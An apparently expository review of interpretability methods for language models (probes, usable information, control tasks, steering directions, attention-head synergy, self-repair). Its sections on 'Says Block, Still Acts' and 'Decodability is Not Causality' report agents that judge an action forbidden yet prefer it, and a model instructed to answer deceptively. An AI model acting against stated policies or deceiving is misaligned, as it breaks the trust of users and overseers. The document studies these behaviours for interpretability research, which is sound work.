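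Banning random tokens is a weak comparison because most tokens in a language model's vocabulary would rarely appear in a math solution, so banning a random selection changes almost nothing. The thinking tokens include "So", "Let", "I", "If", "But" and "To", which are hard to avoid. A fairer control would ban other words that the model uses equally often. Accuracy also did not fall steadily as the ban on thinking tokens grew, and sometimes rose for a while. Qian and colleagues found that models worked around the ban, for example by writing "But wait" when they could not write "Wait".

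Two methods for improving accuracy provide similar evidence. One runs a representation through the same layer a second time whenever the model generates a thinking token. It improved results on three sets of math problems, including a relative gain of 20% for one model on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. Solving twelve problems instead of ten would be a gain of that size. The other method appends a thinking token to a finished answer so that the model continues reasoning. This usually helped when the model had room for more text.

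All three experiments act on words from a list, because the score requires the correct answer, which isn't available while a model is working. They test whether the words are useful, not whether the score identifies useful moments. A researcher could test the score by intervening on the same word, such as "So", both at a peak and elsewhere, and comparing the effects on accuracy.

### How a later study uses the result

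Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, cite the peaks as a discovery about mutual information and build their framework on them. They also repeated the calculation with different kernel widths, and the results depend heavily on the width. The table covers a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 200 problems of each type.

| Kernel width σ | Math problems with a peak | Logic problems with a peak | Commonsense problems with a peak | Average height of math peaks |
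|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 41.5% | 46.5% | 1.51 |
| 25 | 52% | 0% | 9.5% | 0.75 |
| 50 | 62.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 82.5% | 22% | 22% | 0.45 |
| 200 | 94% | 60.5% | 88% | 0.27 |

Yauw and colleagues correctly attribute the fall in peak height to the kernel rather than to the model's reasoning. But the kernel's width also changes which tokens have peaks. On logic problems, the most common peak tokens were punctuation marks at the smallest width and words such as "So" and "The" at the two largest. On math problems, they were punctuation marks, spaces or digits at every width. Qian and colleagues chose their width by searching between 50 and 400, but don't say what they were trying to optimize.

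The peaks also vary between attempts at the same problem. Yauw and colleagues had each of three models solve 200 math problems three times, with random sampling. Of the tokens that were peaks in at least one attempt, only 9% to 28% on average were peaks in all three, depending on the model. They conclude that results from a single attempt can support claims about the overall pattern of peaks but not about particular tokens.

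The most frequent peak in each model was at the first token of the solution. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, that token was "Okay" in all 200 problems that Yauw and colleagues checked. A word that opens every solution carries no information about which answer is correct. The model's representation of that word might still differ from problem to problem, but a score that compares one solution with one answer can't show whether those differences correspond to differences in the answers.

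Yauw and colleagues also compared the peaks with a measure of how late in the network a model settles on each token. Between 63% and 94% of peak tokens were "deep" by that measure. They present this as strong evidence that the tokens most important for reasoning also take the most computation. This could be convergent evidence, since the second measure does not use the answer. However, 46% to 76% of all tokens were deep, so the overlap would be large even if the measures were unrelated.

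## Information that can be read out and information that is used

To find out what a model "knows", researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property X from the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes a text). If the probe works on new examples, they may conclude that the model knows X and acts on it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, examine the use of probes to support claims about a model's "beliefs". They draw on four conditions that a belief should meet: it should generally be true, fit with other beliefs, occur across subjects and guide behavior. A probe's accuracy does not show whether what it detects guides behavior. They also point out that a probe trained to detect true statements might instead detect statements that experts widely believe, since the two labels would nearly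 always match.

Inferring from a probe's result that a model knows X involves three claims: the activations contain information about X, the model's own processing is responsible for that information, and the model uses it when it acts.

### What a layer can contain

The data processing inequality states that processing cannot add information. If a layer's activations R are a function of the input S, then for any property X

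I(X;R) ≤ I(X;S)

The reason is that anyone who has the input could compute the activations from it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that the two sides of the inequality are equal for the language model BERT. The paper assumes that no two sentences produce the same activations, so someone with the activations could in principle recover the sentence. Applying the inequality to that reverse step gives I(X;S) ≤ I(X;R). Under this assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar, or anything else, as the sentence does.

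In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues later proved a similar assumption for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. With probability one, different prompts give different activations at the last token. They found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models. The proof does not cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory.

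The proof holds for random starting weights as well as trained ones. An untrained network therefore has the same mutual information with X as a trained one, so mutual information cannot show that a model has learned anything about X. If a probe detects that an agent's instructions forbid an action, the information may be there simply because the instructions are in the agent's input.

Probes give different estimates for different representations. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which represents a word by the same numbers in every context. In English, the estimated uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The true uncertainty cannot be higher with BERT, because BERT's activations determine the word and the word determines fastText's numbers. The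 Turkish result therefore shows that the probe did not extract all the information in BERT's activations. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should try to measure how easily information can be extracted.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that depends on who is reading. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest average surprise that any predictor f in V can achieve:

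H_V(X|R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(x|r)

Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty when the reader sees R instead of nothing (∅):

I_V(R→X) = H_V(X|∅) − H_V(X|R)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

To see the difference, suppose an action is forbidden in half of all runs, and the prompt encodes whether it is forbidden as the exclusive or (XOR) of two binary digits. The first digit is set by a coin toss, and the second differs from it exactly when the action is forbidden. The reader is a linear probe, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of its inputs.

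| What the probe sees | Mutual information | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| The two digits | 1 bit | 0 |
| The two digits, plus a number that is 1 if they differ | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The second digit only | 0 | 0 |

Neither digit alone is related to the warning, so no weighted sum of the two beats guessing. A layer that compares the digits makes the warning readable. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, such processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

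Usable information can test whether the model's processing is responsible for what a probe finds. If a linear probe can read X from a middle layer but not from the input, the layers in between have made X easier to read. The result depends on V, the set of probes allowed. For example, if X is one bit that records how two digits in the prompt compare, a probe that can compare digits would recover the full bit from the prompt. Claims about use should consider what the rest of the model can extract, which a linear probe only roughly approximates.

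Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. For simple classes of predictors, Xu and colleagues proved that the estimation error with N samples shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. The definition still assumes that the reader has found the best predictor in V, which may take a lot of data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) instead measures what a reader can extract after a given number of examples. This quantity can be negative, because a few examples can mislead the reader. Under certain conditions, it approaches usable information as the number of examples grows. With very little data, predictions from BERT's representations were worse than those from a simple distribution over the labels.

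### Control tasks

A powerful probe can succeed by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags. "Dog" might always be labeled a preposition, for example. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorizing the label for each word. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

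| Probe and layer of the language model ELMo | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Probe with one hidden layer, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear probe, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The more complex probe gains 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the control task, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about how the model represents grammar. The control also changes the comparison between layers, because the first layer's slightly higher accuracy on the real task may come from individual words being easier for a probe to identify there.

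Selectivity compares how easily one probe reads a property and a control label from a model's activations. A control label depends only on the word, and the activations determine the word, so they contain full information even about control labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Pimentel and colleagues add that choosing probes for selectivity penalizes memorization, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

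The ranking can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the model reached 74% on a control task. That result would make it the least selective probe tested, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels reveal only what the probe itself has learned.

### Agents that recognize a forbidden action and prefer it

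Control tasks and usable information concern what information can be read out. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tested whether such information affects what an agent does. They gave three language models scenarios from a simulated workspace, each with a user's task, some facts and a set of tools. They asked the model to judge a proposed action as ALLOW or BLOCK in one version of each scenario, and to choose the next action in another. In the main experiments, the proposed action was possible but the stated policy prohibited it.

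Gemma correctly judged the action to be a violation but still preferred it in all 60 test scenarios. Mistral did so in 35 and Qwen in 16.

Chen and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the safety information fades before the model chooses an action. They trained a linear probe on activations from the judgment version and applied it, unchanged, to activations from the action version. They removed the words ALLOW and BLOCK from the prompts and tested on scenario types the probe had not seen. The probe's AUC for separating unsafe from safe cases was well above 0.5 (chance) in all three models. These AUCs are the best from dozens of layers, which biases them upward, but they make a complete loss of readable information unlikely.

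For each training scenario, they then calculated which small change to the activations would most increase the model's preference for BLOCK over ALLOW, and averaged these changes into a "judgment direction". They built an "action direction" the same way from the model's preference for the forbidden action over its alternatives. Adding each direction to the activations at the same strength had the effects below. Positive values are safer, and effects on action are changes in log-probability per token.

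| Model | Probe AUC | Judgment direction, effect on judgment | Judgment direction, effect on action | Action direction, effect on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.875 | 0.88 | 0.0020 | 0.0951 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.840 | 42.66 | −0.0017 | 0.0457 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.756 | 6.52 | 0.0007 | 0.0641 |

The judgment direction had only 2.1%, 3.6% and 1.0% of the action direction's effect on action, and in Gemma that small effect was toward unsafe action. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because Chen and colleagues designed the action direction to change the action score, and most other directions in a space with more than 5,000 dimensions would have much less effect on it.

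A second test used a fairer baseline, a random direction. The prompt contained the line "Safety judgment: BLOCK", followed by a request for the final action. Pushing the activations further along the judgment direction just before the word BLOCK strongly affected the judgment, but the effect on the later action was statistically indistinguishable from that of a random push of the same size.

The second test kept the written judgment the same throughout, so it did not measure how that word affects the action. When Chen and colleagues changed the written judgment in the prompt from ALLOW to BLOCK, the action score became safer by 0.13 in Qwen, 0.10 in Gemma and 0.15 in Mistral. These effects are larger than those of the action direction in the table. The paper's subtitle, which refers to why safety judgments "fail to govern action", is too broad, because the written judgment had a clear effect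 on the action even though the internal state behind a judgment had little.

The experiments show that behavior can't always be inferred from readable information. A researcher who used the probe to predict that Gemma would avoid forbidden actions would have been wrong in every test scenario. However, the experiments measured preferences among scored actions in a simulation, so they don't show how often a deployed agent would break a rule.

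### Probes that point in the wrong direction

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that probing shows that a concept can be decoded, and that claiming the model encodes the concept requires evidence that the model uses it. The obvious test is to change the activations along the direction the probe reads and see whether behavior changes, but the probe may have found a direction the model doesn't use.

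Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the directions that linear probes find for people's birth years. They took the model's activations for one person, replaced the component along a probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's answer moved to the second person's decade. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention, even though this probe fitted the birth years much better than the alternatives did. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, fitted them less well but reduced the swap error to 7.1. A direction optimized for the swap reached 6.4.

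The explanation is in the formula for the probe's weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the penalty and n the number of examples. Suppose the model uses a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, which gets a weight of 0.5 when there is no penalty. Another direction barely varies, with variance 0.0001, and has a covariance of 0.0001 by chance, which is typical for 8,000 examples. Its weight is 1, twice as large. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.001.

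The same failure occurred in a small transformer when Emneby and colleagues used every possible short sequence, so sampling noise is not the only cause. If an intervention changes nothing, the researcher may therefore have changed the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by checking that intervening on their judgment direction changed judgments.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines in finer detail the difference between what a probe reads and what a model uses. The researchers studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to express the model's activations as sums of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer reversed up to 27% of answers,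 compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The gap was narrower, 12.2% against 8.5%, when they selected features on half the data and tested on the other half.

In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", and the model did not become more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues therefore claim that they controlled the model's output, not that they restored its honesty. They also checked that the model still gave a valid answer after each removal, since we could learn little about the changed part from an intervention that simply broke the model.

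*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to steer a model's reasoning along a probe's gradient. The setup failed a check specified in advance, so the paper calls the result uninterpretable and draws no causal conclusion.

### Attention heads ranked by synergy

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, used intervention to test an information-theoretic measure. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. As each model wrote 100 tokens in response to six kinds of prompts, they recorded the size (the L2 norm) of every head's output at each token. They then applied a version of partial information decomposition to every pair of heads and ranked heads by how far synergy outweighed redundancy in their pairs. For one model, they used larger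 components, called experts, instead of heads. The most synergistic components were in the middle layers. In a model with saved training checkpoints, this pattern emerged during training.

Two experiments tested whether these heads matter. Removing heads in order from the most synergistic changed the models' output probabilities more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than adding noise to random heads, and adding noise to the most redundant heads reduced it least. Riedl and Rosas describe this as evidence that the synergistic core is "causally necessary" for tasks that require integration, although the experiments compared synergistic heads with redundant ones only by adding noise, not by removing heads.

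The results are good evidence that the ranking picks out important heads, but weaker evidence that synergy makes them important, partly because of what the measure leaves out. It reduces each head's output, a long list of numbers, to a single number, its size. If a head produces (1, 0) for "allowed" and (0, 1) for "forbidden", the size is 1 in both cases, so the recorded activity does not distinguish them. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and note that they left out the model's other main components, the multilayer perceptrons. Because the measure is pairwise, it would also miss information that exists only in a combination of three or more heads.

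The measure can also be positive for unrelated heads, as pairwise synergy was for two agents that only repeat their own states. It counts "persistent" synergy, which is information that is synergistic at one token and still synergistic at the next. For those agents, persistent synergy is 2 bits, which equals all the information their present states carry about their next ones, because the positive and negative values for the other kinds of information cancel out. Heads whose activity changes slowly could therefore rank as synergistic without integrating any information. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer, matched for how slowly their activity changes, would help separate these explanations.

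Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also retrained parts of a small math model. With reinforcement learning, updating only the more synergistic half of the heads improved MATH accuracy more than updating the redundant half or a random half. With supervised training, which heads they updated made no significant difference. They suggest that synergy matters for generalization and not for memorization, but this explanation needs to be tested on tasks chosen to separate the two.

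### What removal cannot show

If removing a component changes behavior, the model depended on it in that setting, but the model may also have been using a component whose removal changes nothing, because other parts can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads, especially in later layers, though the repair was imperfect. It compared each head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with the fall in that score after the head was removed. If a head contributes 2 points and the score falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5.

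A small effect from disrupting redundant heads is hard to interpret because other heads can compensate. If two heads carry the same warning and either is enough to stop an action, the action goes ahead only if both are removed. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would probably conclude that the model doesn't use the warning. In the scrambled example, by contrast, losing either digit destroys the warning. Greater damage from removing synergistic parts therefore follows from the definition, but one would expect the same from removing any parts that lack a backup.

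Removing a component also doesn't identify what information it carried. A model may do worse at math without a head because the head tracked the numbers, or because later layers received activations unlike those in training. Swapping in activations from another real input makes unusual activations less likely and allows a more specific prediction. If a direction carries birth year, replacing the value for someone born in the 1920s with the value for someone born in the 1980s should move the answer to the 1980s, whereas a general loss of ability would only make the answer less accurate.
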